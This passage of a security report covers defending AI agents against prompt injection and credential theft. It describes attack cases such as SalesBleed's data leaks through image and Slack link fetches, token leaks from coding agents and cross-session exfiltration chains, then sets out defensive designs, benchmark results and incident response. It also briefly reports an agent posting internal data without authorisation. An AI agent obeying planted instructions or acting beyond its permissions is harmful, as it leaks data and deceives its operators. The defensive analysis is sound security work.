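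Salesforce's list of trusted addresses should have blocked step 4, but the filter mishandled some domain endings and special characters. After the data had left, Agentforce could still show the employee a message saying it had blocked the content. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce had begun enforcing this list after ForcedLeak, a similar weakness in Agentforce.

Data could also leave through Slack, because Slack automatically fetches links to show previews. Agentforce could also reply in Slack threads without anyone's approval or any sign of who had prompted the message, so the outsider could send staff phishing messages in the agent's name.

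Zenity reported the problems on 1 June and confirmed the last fix on 21 September. Salesforce repaired the address filter, labelled the agent's Slack messages and made the agent ask for confirmation by default before posting. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) found no real attack in the public material and notes that the address list was never meant to prevent prompt injection. The repairs closed the routes for sending data out, but a planted instruction may still mislead the agent.

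Similar flaws keep appearing in other products. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) records weaknesses in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio that let attackers extract data through public forms. Both weaknesses have since been patched. On 3 December, Simonovich's *ReLeak* (2026) described three ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by email without the user clicking anything.

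### Keep untrusted text away from write access

Fendley and colleagues call a workflow hijackable if an outsider's text enters the prompt, credentials are available while the agent runs, and the agent can disclose them. Removing any one of these conditions stops the theft.

The support agent could be split into two agents, a reader and an actor. The reader opens the ticket but has no credentials for other systems. It fills in a short form with the product, the type of problem and the urgency, each chosen from a fixed list. Ordinary code checks the form and passes it to the actor, which has the credentials but never receives the ticket. If the form had a free-text field, the reader could copy the malicious instructions into it, and the split would provide little protection.

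The drawback is that customers' problems don't always fit a form. A third component could draft the reply, using the full ticket and whatever the actor found. It would have no tools, and code would send its draft only to the customer who wrote the ticket. A malicious ticket could still distort the reply, but it could not make the drafter look anything up.

One setting can be enough to keep credentials out of a coding agent's reach. *GitInject* (2026) describes an instruction that made a Codex-based reviewer reveal a GitHub token stored on disk. A Gemini-based workflow was not exposed because its setup never wrote the token to disk. *GitInject* also recommends letting only a repository's members or owner start the agent. A support agent can't use that defence because it has to handle tickets from strangers.

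### Enforce the rules outside the model

An agent may not follow a rule in its instructions, because the model weighs that rule against the attacker's text. Fendley and colleagues hijacked Google's coding agent even though it had a warning that the user's text was untrusted. A gateway, which is ordinary code between the agent and its tools, is more reliable. It checks each proposed call against the rules, then forwards or refuses it. For example, it can allow the agent to read a contract only if the contract belongs to the customer who opened the ticket, regardless of what the ticket says.

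Fendley and colleagues tested nine combinations of agent and model. On average, their tool needed 1.0 to 2.3 attempts to overcome the warnings and the model's own refusals, and 2.3 to 6.0 to get past the restrictions in code as well. Two general-purpose attack methods got past the restrictions in code only in the one agent where they were weak. The restrictions in code helped, but those in use could still be bypassed. For example, Google's agent could run only a few commands, and the software removed secrets from those commands' environment. But the process that started the commands still held the secrets, and a permitted command could read them there.

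Lists of forbidden commands are especially weak. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews a study of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which between 69.0% and 98.6% could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass. Anthropic's repair after Comment and Control also forbade specific commands. It is safer to list the actions the agent may take and refuse everything else, and for the support agent that list is short.

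### Restrict where data can go

The gateway also has to control requests that can send data out without appearing to. Zenity traces the image technique to a June 2023 demonstration against a Bing agent. Visiting web pages can also reveal data. In a July 2026 case described by Willison (2026), researchers got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following one link per letter on the researchers' website. Anthropic blocked this method by stopping its web tool from following links found in pages it had fetched.

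The support agent needs to reach only a few destinations. The gateway can send replies only to the address on the customer's account, remove images, and allow links only to the company's own help pages. It can build messages to engineers from a template that contains only a ticket number. A network rule should block all other outgoing connections, because a filter can have flaws, as Salesforce's did.

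These rules do not help if the attacker is allowed to receive messages. The coding agents had to use GitHub, and their secrets leaked through it. The support agent has to answer customers, including malicious ones, so the company must also limit what the agent can read while it works on each ticket.

### Fix the tools and resources before the agent reads the ticket

Invariant Labs proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. Under this rule, the gateway would have blocked access to the private repositories in its demonstration after the agent opened the public one. The rule also blocks legitimate work that spans two repositories.

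The equivalent for the support agent is a task record, which code creates when a ticket arrives. It lists the ticket, one customer, that customer's servers, the permitted tools and an expiry time. The model sees the ticket only after the record is created, so nothing in the ticket's text can add to the record. If the job needs more access, an employee has to open a new task. The code should take the customer's identity from the login used to submit the ticket, not from the text, where an attacker could claim to be another company.

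Permissions can also end before the task does. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a design that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is complete. The support agent could lose access to the contract once it has checked the service level, before it changes any servers.

The record should also contain a copy of the ticket that can't be edited. Fendley and colleagues describe attackers who submit harmless text, wait for it to pass a check, and then change it before the agent reads it.

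### Ask a person about specific risky actions

Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user in the GitHub demonstration could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Most requests are presumably legitimate, so a user who approves nearly all of them is likely to miss a malicious one.

This is another reason to reserve approval prompts for the few risky actions already listed for the support agent, such as replies to an address not on the ticket. Code should extract the recipient, the record and the change from the tool call and show them on the approval screen. The agent's explanation is unreliable because the ticket that misled the agent can also shape what it tells the employee. No part of the action should run until the employee answers. Antipov reports that in Kiro, a coding tool, data could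 leave before the user clicked to allow it.

People can review reversible actions afterward. Rashidi describes YoloFS, whose designers examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between unrestricted file access and constant approval requests. YoloFS stages an agent's changes and keeps snapshots so that people can inspect and undo them. But nobody can recall a contract emailed to a stranger, so approval requests are best kept for actions that send data out or create lasting access.

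### One malicious ticket, step by step

Suppose the attacker is a real customer with a valid login who opens a ticket about slow service. The ticket includes instructions for the agent to fetch a competitor's contract, send out the contract price, post a fake login link for the engineer on duty and add servers. The competitor also has an open ticket, so the agent's CRM token would let it read the contract.

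| What the attacker needs | What stops it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| The ticket reaches the agent | Nothing, because customers must be able to write | The reader sees the instructions |
| The instructions reach the actor | The reader passes on only checked fields | The reader may choose the wrong problem type or urgency |
| The agent reads the competitor's contract | The task record names one customer, and the gateway refuses the rest | The agent reads the attacker's own contract |
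| The price leaves the company | The gateway removes images and outside links and fixes the recipient | The reply to the attacker can contain anything the agent has read |
| The engineer gets a false login link | The template allows only a ticket number | The engineer gets a needless alert |
| The agent adds servers | The size limit, with approval needed above it | The company pays for up to two unneeded servers |

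The third row matters most because the destination rules would not protect the price if the agent could read the competitor's contract. The attacker is the proper recipient of the reply, so those rules would let it through. In the last row, every rule permits the harmful action, since adding two servers is a normal response to a complaint about slow service. The company has to set the limit on added servers at a loss it can accept.

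### What tests of these defences have found

The Open Agent Passport, which checks each tool call against a policy before the call runs, has the best result in Rashidi's survey. With a strict policy, attackers' success rate fell from 74.6% to 0%. The designers assume that nobody has compromised the checking software. A policy that refused every call would also score 0%, so judging the result also requires measuring how much legitimate work the policy allows.

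*Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) measured both sides on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with agents that handle banking, travel, office work and Slack. Its gateway combined 46 fixed rules, a language model that judged each action, and a later check of files and call sequences.

| Defences switched on | Malicious tasks blocked, of 27 | Legitimate tasks allowed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 1 | 95 |
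| Fixed rules and later check | 1 | 95 |
| All three | 4 | 95 |

The full gateway blocked only 14.8% of the AgentDojo attacks, and with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be from 6% to 33%. It stopped every harmful request in another benchmark, which covers crimes such as writing malware. Much of the rule set targeted shell commands and suspicious patterns, while the AgentDojo attacks used ordinary functions for sending money and email. A language model without these rules caught 59.3% of the AgentDojo attacks, but that figure does not measure how much legitimate work it would refuse.

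The gateway also did not have the user's request, so it could not distinguish a payment the user wanted from one the attacker wanted. Zhang and Jiang estimate that it could block 40 to 60% if it had the user's goal. Pasting the goal into the gateway's input was not enough, however, and they conclude that the gateway has to compare the goal and the action in a structured way. The support agent's task record would allow that kind of comparison, because code can check whether the customer in a call matches the customer in the record.

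The later check raised detection of hijacked agents from 43.3% to 93.3% on 300 harmful scenarios, but Zhang and Jiang wrote those scenarios after tuning the system and warn that they are not an independent test. The same check did not improve results on AgentDojo, so a company should test a gateway on its own tools before relying on a published score.

Checks in code add almost no delay. The fixed rules took a median of 0.055 milliseconds and the later check about 0.038. The language model costs more because the gateway takes a majority vote of three answers, but a filter that lets trivial actions skip this step cut the cost by about 70%. Separating an agent's components adds more delay. IsolateGPT, which Rashidi cites, keeps third-party components apart and added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested.

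### Harmless steps that combine into harm

A gateway that checks each call separately can approve every step of an attack. Zhang and Jiang found this in chains where an agent reads data and later sends it out. Blocking the read would stop legitimate work, and sending the data may look normal. A gateway can handle short chains by recording what the agent has read. For example, once the agent has opened a customer's contract, the gateway could allow messages only to that customer until the task ends.

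This memory is lost if the attacker spreads the steps over several sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) gives an example in which an agent lists files in one session, reads a configuration file in the next, summarises the credentials in a third and sends out a "report" in a fourth. In another example, a secret moves between applications, starting as a configuration value, reappearing as ordinary prose in a weekly digest and leaving as an attachment to a status update. By then, nothing marks the text as coming from a protected source.

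In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a real espionage campaign that used the same principle. An AI agent did roughly 80 to 90% of the work, and the attackers had convinced it, over many sessions, that it was doing authorised security testing. The case shows that dividing up an attack works, but the attackers ran the agent themselves rather than manipulating a company's own.

Azarafrooz built a benchmark with 26 kinds of cross-session attack and seven roles for the agent, one of them customer support. It has two sets of 54 scenarios. The first hides the attack among other messages, and the second also rewords it so that single sessions look less suspicious. Azarafrooz compared three detectors that used the same Claude model:

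- One judged each session alone. It lost about half its detection rate between the first set and the second.
- One read every incoming message from all sessions in order. It also lost about half, although the messages fitted easily into the model's context window.
- One kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. Its detection rate held up, and it did best on both sets.

A detector that reads everything can also be misled by fragments that are harmless alone but combine into an instruction. The results favour a small, selective memory, but Azarafrooz designed both the test and the winning detector, used one family of models and did not refine the prompts. The benchmark is too small to predict detection rates in a working company.

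A company can also make such chains harder to build by giving the support agent no memory between tickets and having code delete its working files after each one. An attacker then has fewer places to leave parts of the chain. Text planted in the CRM or the ticket archive would still persist, as the planted enquiry did in SalesBleed.

### What strict rules cost

Zhang and Jiang's gateway refused 2 of 97 legitimate tasks. At that rate, staff at a company with 1,000 tickets a day would have to handle about 20 refusals. A gateway strict enough to stop most attacks would probably refuse more, and a support agent that often hands work back to staff may not be worth running.

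The strictest rules should apply only where a mistake would be serious. The agent can explain a feature from public help pages with hardly any restrictions, because it needs no customer data. Reading a contract requires a task record, and sending anything to a new address requires a person. If the gateway blocks a call, the agent can pass that step to an employee and finish the rest of the ticket.

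Strict rules also prevent some errors that involve no attacker. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions in up to 17.1% of cases. In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted on an internal forum without authorisation, exposing operational data for two hours, according to Zhang and Jiang. An approval step could have caught the post.

The people who write the rules make mistakes too. Rashidi found that every enforcement method in the survey assumes an honest policy author, and that none handles errors in the policy. If someone writes "any customer with an open ticket" where the rule should name one customer, the gateway will still enforce it. The company can catch such errors by adding a few malicious tickets to the typical ones it replays when permissions change.

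## Detect misuse, revoke access and recover

Some misuse will get past narrow permissions and a strict gateway, for example when a thief with a valid token works through a vendor's own servers. The company has to notice the misuse in its logs, cut off the access and replace every secret the thief may have copied. Much of this work limits what a thief can do with data already copied, because the copying can finish before the company responds. At Cloudflare it took just over three minutes.

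### What the logs should contain

The support agent leaves traces in its own record of tool calls, the gateway, the authorization server and each of the six systems. In July, the IETF (2026), which develops OAuth and many other internet standards, published a draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), that lists the minimum such logs must contain. Each record must identify the agent, the user it acts for, the tool or resource, and the requested action. It must also show whether the system allowed the action, the time, and an identifier that links related requests. The log must include any risk rating that influenced a decision, and every later revocation with its cause. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with a new version, but it is not yet a standard.

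The list leaves out the network address a request came from and the amount of data it returned. A company should record both, because they were among the clearest traces in the Drift and Klue thefts. It should not record the tokens themselves, and the draft recommends logging a token's identifier or hash instead.

Connected services don't always record this information in one place. Datadog found that Salesforce's API usage summary includes the network address but not the client string, the name a program sends to identify itself in each request. Two more detailed Salesforce logs include both. Klue's application appeared under one field name in login records and another in API records, so searching only one field would have missed the other set of records. Huntress warns that some services release access logs only on request, which can take hours. A company should therefore find out before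 an incident which logs it can read directly.

Before the theft, Klue kept its logs in separate stores. Afterward, it connected them to a system that searches all of them for anomalies.

Companies also need to keep logs long enough to trace an intrusion back to its start. Google Workspace keeps its OAuth records for six months by default on many subscriptions, according to Trend Micro. That was enough for the Vercel case, where about two months passed between the malware infection at Context.ai and the announcement. The Salesloft intrusion began on 22 March 2025, and Salesloft revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. A company that kept logs for 90 days and started investigating on 20 August would have had no records from before 22 May, so it couldn't have seen how the intruder first got in. A year of logs would cover both cases with some margin.

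### Which signals matter

| Signal | Example | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A connector used from a new network | Cloudflare's intruder changed hosting companies before the bulk copy | Vendors move servers, and thieves can rent from the vendor's own cloud provider |
| An unfamiliar client string | The Klue thieves' scripts used different strings from Klue's connector | A thief can copy the usual string |
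| Unfamiliar queries | Cloudflare's intruder listed every type of record and looked up the API limits | A new connector may do the same during setup |
| A burst of failed requests | The Klue thieves queried tables that were too large or closed to them | A faulty software update looks similar |
| Bulk export | Cloudflare's intruder copied all the support cases | The theft may be over before anyone reads the alert |
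| A new grant | Callers talked employees into authorising a fake data-loading tool | Employees connect legitimate tools every week |
| A provider's warning of a leaked key | OpenAI wrote to a Vercel customer | The key may have leaked from somewhere else |

At Cloudflare, the most useful early signal was probably a request for the list of record types, which the intruder made one second after first logging in and four and a half days before the bulk copy. A chatbot that has been running for months has little need for that list. The network address was a weaker signal at that point, because the intruder and Drift both used Amazon's cloud.

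Comparing a connector's address with the ones it normally uses is better than checking it against lists of known malicious addresses. Such lists would not have helped much against the Klue thieves, because Huntress found that only one of the first four addresses Klue published had any history of threat activity. Client strings can also be compared with the ones a connector normally sends. Kinsella (2026), in *The impact of the Klue breach on Tines and our customers*, gives the normal string for Klue's connector so that other companies can search for Klue traffic that lacks it. Tines, which makes workflow automation software, was one of the victims.

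Once a thief has an employee's account, the next signal is the account accessing a system it has never used. Trend Micro considers this move from a connected application into internal systems the most valuable step to detect. It also recommends watching for mailbox searches for terms such as "API key" and for new mail-forwarding rules.

Logs of who read data matter as much as logs of who changed it. Vercel found a small number of additional victims when it rechecked its logs of who had read environment variables. A company that logs only changes could not have run that search.

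### Why an agent's normal behaviour is hard to define

Anomaly detection usually compares an account's activity with its past. An employee who reads 40 customer records a day and suddenly reads 4,000 stands out. Misuse of the support agent's account is harder to spot because the agent may normally make five calls for one ticket and 200 for the next, at any hour, and a new model or prompt can change its behavior overnight. IDPro's *Assembly Required* adds that most running copies of agents last only seconds or minutes, so a single copy has almost no history to compare against.

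Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when an agent makes many calls. Suppose the support agent makes 20,000 calls a day and a detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff get 20 false alarms a day and, at 15 minutes each, spend five hours checking them. They will probably raise the alert threshold, which makes it harder to detect a thief who acts slowly.

Trend Micro warns that detection thresholds based on human-paced attacks may miss faster attacks that use AI. It suggests reviewing the thresholds for how many different resources a session touches, how varied its queries are and how quickly it recovers from errors. A capable agent doing legitimate work may score high on all three, so the company needs to test these measures on its own agents first.

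Fixed rules are more reliable where the agent's job is narrow. The support agent never needs to list record types, export in bulk, create keys or approve new grants, so a single attempt at any of these justifies an alert, however busy the agent is. The company can also compare the data the agent reads with the tasks it was given. If 400 customers have open tickets and the CRM token has been used to read the contracts of 3,000, something is wrong even if each request looked ordinary. This comparison uses the agent's total activity, so it works however many short-lived copies share the tasks.

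### How quickly companies responded

| Incident | Known period of access | When access ended | When others learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 8 to at least 18 August 2025 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August | Cloudflare on 23 August, its affected customers on 2 September |
| Klue | 11 to 12 June 2026 | 12 June, according to Klue | Klue's general alert on 13 June |
| Vercel | March to April 2026 | Not published | Public announcement on 19 April |

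The thieves in the Drift breach had access for at least ten days. Cloudflare learned of the theft six days after the intruder copied its support cases, and Cloudflare's customers learned ten days after that. A customer who had pasted an AWS key into a support ticket was therefore exposed for 16 days before receiving a direct warning.

Klue responded much faster, with roughly a day between the first known activity and the shutdown, but that was long enough for the attackers to copy the data of more than a dozen companies. Datadog dates the revocation of all customers' credentials to 13 June, a day later than Klue does. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* (2026) reports that Salesforce disabled its side of the integration only on 17 June. The difference seems to have had little effect, since Tines found no unauthorised access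 after 12 June and OneTrust (2026), another victim, cites Salesforce for the same two dates.

Klue's customers took longer to learn whether the thieves had reached them. The general alert did not identify the affected companies. Autodesk (2026) received a notice on 16 June, although it did not use the Salesforce or Gong integrations and lost nothing. OneTrust identified the activity in its own Salesforce account on 17 June, and Recorded Future (2026) confirmed its losses the same day. A customer should start searching its own logs at the first general notice instead of waiting for an individual one.

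One Vercel customer reported receiving a leaked-key warning nine days before Vercel announced the intrusion. Trend Micro cautions that this single report does not prove Vercel knew of the intrusion on that date, and Vercel has not published when it first noticed anything unusual. Still, when a key is stored in only one place, a warning that it has leaked is strong evidence of where to look. Such warnings should go to the security team on duty rather than to the inbox of the developer who created the key.

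People are too slow to stop data copying that takes three minutes, so the connected service or gateway has to pause the connector automatically when it breaks one of the fixed rules. A person can then decide whether to restore it. Pausing the support agent's connector by mistake only means that staff answer tickets by hand for a while. A mistaken pause on a connector that handles payments could do much more harm, so the company might slow that connector down instead.

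### The order of response

After a theft, the company has to close every route that the stolen credential opened without giving the thief a replacement. The following order does this:

1. **Disable the connector** at the connected service and stop the agent. Otherwise the agent's software may respond to a refused token by requesting a new one, and an intruder who is still inside the vendor's systems could collect that too.
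2. **Revoke the grants and refresh tokens** at the service that issued them. Removing the connector from the agent's own settings may leave them valid.
3. **Replace the client secret**, so that a refresh token missed in step 2 no longer works with the copy the thief may have.
4. **End active sessions.** Huntress warns that revoking an integration may not be enough, because a session already opened with a stolen credential may continue.
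5. **Search the exposed data for secrets.** This covers everything the thief could read, unless the logs show reliably what the thief copied.
6. **Rotate the secrets found, starting with those that have the largest reach.**
7. **Reconnect with narrower access** after the vendor has explained how it removed the intruder.

Someone should save the logs and request missing ones at the same time as step 1. If other staff are available, they can also start step 5 immediately, because the thief may already be searching the same text.

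Deleting a project, or even a whole account, is a poor substitute for rotating the credentials stored in it. Vercel told customers that deletion would not remove the risk, since a stolen database password still opens the database. Replacing a credential in Vercel's settings was not enough either because, as Trend Micro points out, programs already deployed there keep the old value until they are redeployed. An owner who forgets this may find the old key still in use and leave it valid to keep the program running, which lets the thief keep using it too. The safe sequence is to create the new key, redeploy every program that needs it, and then revoke the old key at its issuer.

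### Cloudflare's clean-up

Salesloft had already revoked the Drift connections by the time Cloudflare learned of the theft. Cloudflare still disabled the Drift user account in Salesforce, revoked the client's identifier and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. These steps guarded against leftover sessions and any other way back in through the vendor's software.

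Cloudflare then disconnected every outside integration from Salesforce, including those with no known connection to Drift. It also replaced the credentials for its other internet services. These steps went further than the evidence required and presumably disrupted some work, but the company did not yet know what the intruder had learned from the support cases, so it could not safely decide which integrations to leave connected.

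Cloudflare's logs showed that the intruder had not copied attachments, so staff only had to search the text of the cases. They checked what their scanners flagged, found 104 Cloudflare tokens and rotated each one immediately.

Cloudflare reconnected the other services one at a time between 26 and 29 August, each with new secrets and stricter controls. On 2 September it notified affected customers by email and a dashboard banner.

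The clean-up followed almost exactly the order above, but it started late. According to Cloudflare's timeline, the company rotated the 104 tokens between 26 and 29 August, so the thief had had more than a week to use any that still worked. Cloudflare could not revoke keys that other companies had issued, so for those it could only warn customers. Sending the warning on 25 August, before the analysis was complete, would have alarmed some customers needlessly but given the others eight more days to act.

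Some victims need to rotate fewer credentials. Tines uses a separate system for customer support, so its Salesforce records contained little support material. The company searched those records, contacted the few customers whose sensitive information it found, and advised against a general rotation of Tines credentials.

### How long rotation takes

Trend Micro estimates that a company with 50 projects at Vercel may keep 500 to 1,500 variables there. If all of them are secrets, the working time is:

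hours = credentials × minutes for each ÷ (60 × number of people)

At ten minutes each, the result for a team of four is:

| Credentials | Total work | Time for four people | Eight-hour working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 83.3 person-hours | 20.8 hours | 2.6 |
| 1,500 | 250 person-hours | 62.5 hours | 7.8 |

Ten minutes per credential is an assumption. It may be enough time to create a key, change one setting and delete the old key, but not to find an unknown owner or redeploy an old program. At 30 minutes each, 1,500 credentials would take the same team 187.5 hours, or more than four working weeks.

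The order in which credentials are replaced therefore matters more than the total number. Four people can rotate 24 credentials in the first hour. If they work through 1,500 in random order, a cloud administrator's key has an even chance of still being valid after 31 hours of work. If they use the map of what each credential reaches, they can replace that key within minutes. Trend Micro recommends an order by type: cloud credentials first, then databases, payment services, login secrets, other API keys and monitoring. That is a sensible default for a company without a map, but a map should override it, because the default would put a monitoring key near the end even if that key could create other keys.

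Adding staff helps only up to a point, because finishing 1,500 rotations in one eight-hour day would take 32 people who all know the systems. A script that cut the work to one minute per rotation would let the original four people finish in 6.25 hours. Companies that keep their keys in a vault or broker are already closer to this kind of automation.

### Automatic revocation and its gaps

Revoking access in six systems by hand requires using six administration screens, and different people may be in charge of each. The Shared Signals Framework standard lets one system notify others of a security event. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved it as final in September 2025, along with two standards that define the events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) covers changes to sessions, and Risk Information Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers changes to accounts.

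If the support agent's systems all supported it, a revocation would work like this:

1. In advance, each service registers with the company's identity provider to receive certain events.
2. After an alert, an engineer disables the support agent at the identity provider.
3. The identity provider sends each service a signed message stating that the agent's session has been revoked. Services can also collect their messages at intervals, which adds some delay.
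4. Each service checks the signature, ends the agent's sessions and discards any stored decision to let it in.

The IETF draft for agents requires a service that receives such a message to enforce it "without undue delay", but sets no limit in seconds. The company should agree on a limit with each vendor, because a service that checks for messages every ten minutes would have missed all of the copying at Cloudflare.

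Limited product support is the larger problem. OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025) lists eight implementations tested in October 2025, most from makers of identity and device-management products. Google, Jamf and Omnissa passed only as senders, so the test did not show that they could act on signals from others. Salesforce and Slack were not on the list. They may have added support since, but an administrator should ask for a demonstration before relying on it.

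Products that support the standard may still handle different events. A profile setting out the minimum requirements was close to approval in mid-2026, but reviewers asked for changes, and in September the working group decided to restart the review (OpenID Foundation, *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification*, 2026). A February draft allowed a product to comply without supporting every use case (OpenID Foundation, *CAEP Interoperability Profile*, 2026). A product advertised as "compliant" may therefore not end sessions.

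Disabling the support agent in the identity provider does not affect its monitoring and provisioning keys, which were issued elsewhere, unless the services link those keys to the agent's account there. The same is true of OAuth tokens from a vendor's own authorization server. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that would make such a server revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. It is also a draft, and its February version was due to expire on 29 August. The request is designed around users, and Ana's delegated tokens name her as the user, so revoking them this way could log her out along with her agent.

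No signal goes out until somebody notices the theft. Automatic revocation would not have stopped the copying at Cloudflare, which ended three days before Salesloft acted. But a signal sent on 20 August could have told Cloudflare about the problem three days sooner.

### A drill that tests the whole response

Unlike a written plan, a drill can show whether old tokens stop working, if it starts with a decoy and ends with an attempt to use every revoked credential.

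A decoy credential looks real but opens nothing. No program has a reason to use it, so any attempt to do so is a sign that someone has been reading where they should not. The Drift intruder tested a Cloudflare token early on with TruffleHog, a common secret-finding tool. That test sent a request to the token's issuer, so a decoy in the same place would have raised an alarm. The company should plant a different decoy in each location, such as a ticket, a chat channel and the token store, so that the alarm also shows where the leak occurred. The scanner that removes keys from tickets needs an exception for the decoy, or it will remove that too. Decoys will not detect a thief who copies data without testing the keys.

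For the drill, the company also creates a test credential of each type the support agent uses, with access only to invented records. It then runs these steps:

1. Before the drill, confirm that every test credential works. Otherwise a later refusal proves nothing.
2. Have a tester use the decoy from an outside network, without warning the staff on duty. Start the clock.
3. Record when the alert arrives, when someone identifies the affected connector, and when they finish revoking access.
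4. Throughout, have a script send a harmless request with each old credential every 30 seconds. Try the refresh token only after revocation, because some servers end a grant when they see the same refresh token twice.
5. Send the same requests with the replacement credentials. If these fail as well, the service may simply be down.
6. Ask someone who did not plan the drill to reconstruct it from the logs.

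Suppose the tester uses the decoy at 10:00, the alert arrives at 10:03 and staff start revoking access at 10:20. The results below are invented, but the earlier sections give reason to expect each failure.

| Old test credential | Revoked | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRM refresh token | 10:20 | Refused at 10:21 | Revocation worked |
| CRM access token | 10:20 | Accepted until 10:47 | The CRM accepts access tokens until they expire |
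| Ticketing token, used through an MCP server | 10:22 | Accepted until 10:52 | The MCP server had stored its earlier decision |
| Monitoring key | 10:24 | Refused from 10:25 | Revocation worked |
| Cloud session opened with the service account | 10:26 | Still accepted at 12:00 | Deleting the account's key did not end the session |

When staff finished their list at 10:26, a thief would still have had access to the CRM for another 21 minutes and to the cloud for at least an hour and a half. If staff had reported then that the thief was locked out, they would have been wrong. Estimates of how long a stolen token stays useful should use these measured times.

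The company should fix the cloud session first, because it cannot see when that session ends, and then repeat the drill with the same credentials. It should also run the drill whenever it adds a connector. At least one drill should be run with the vendor's help, to check whether the vendor's copies of the old tokens fail too.
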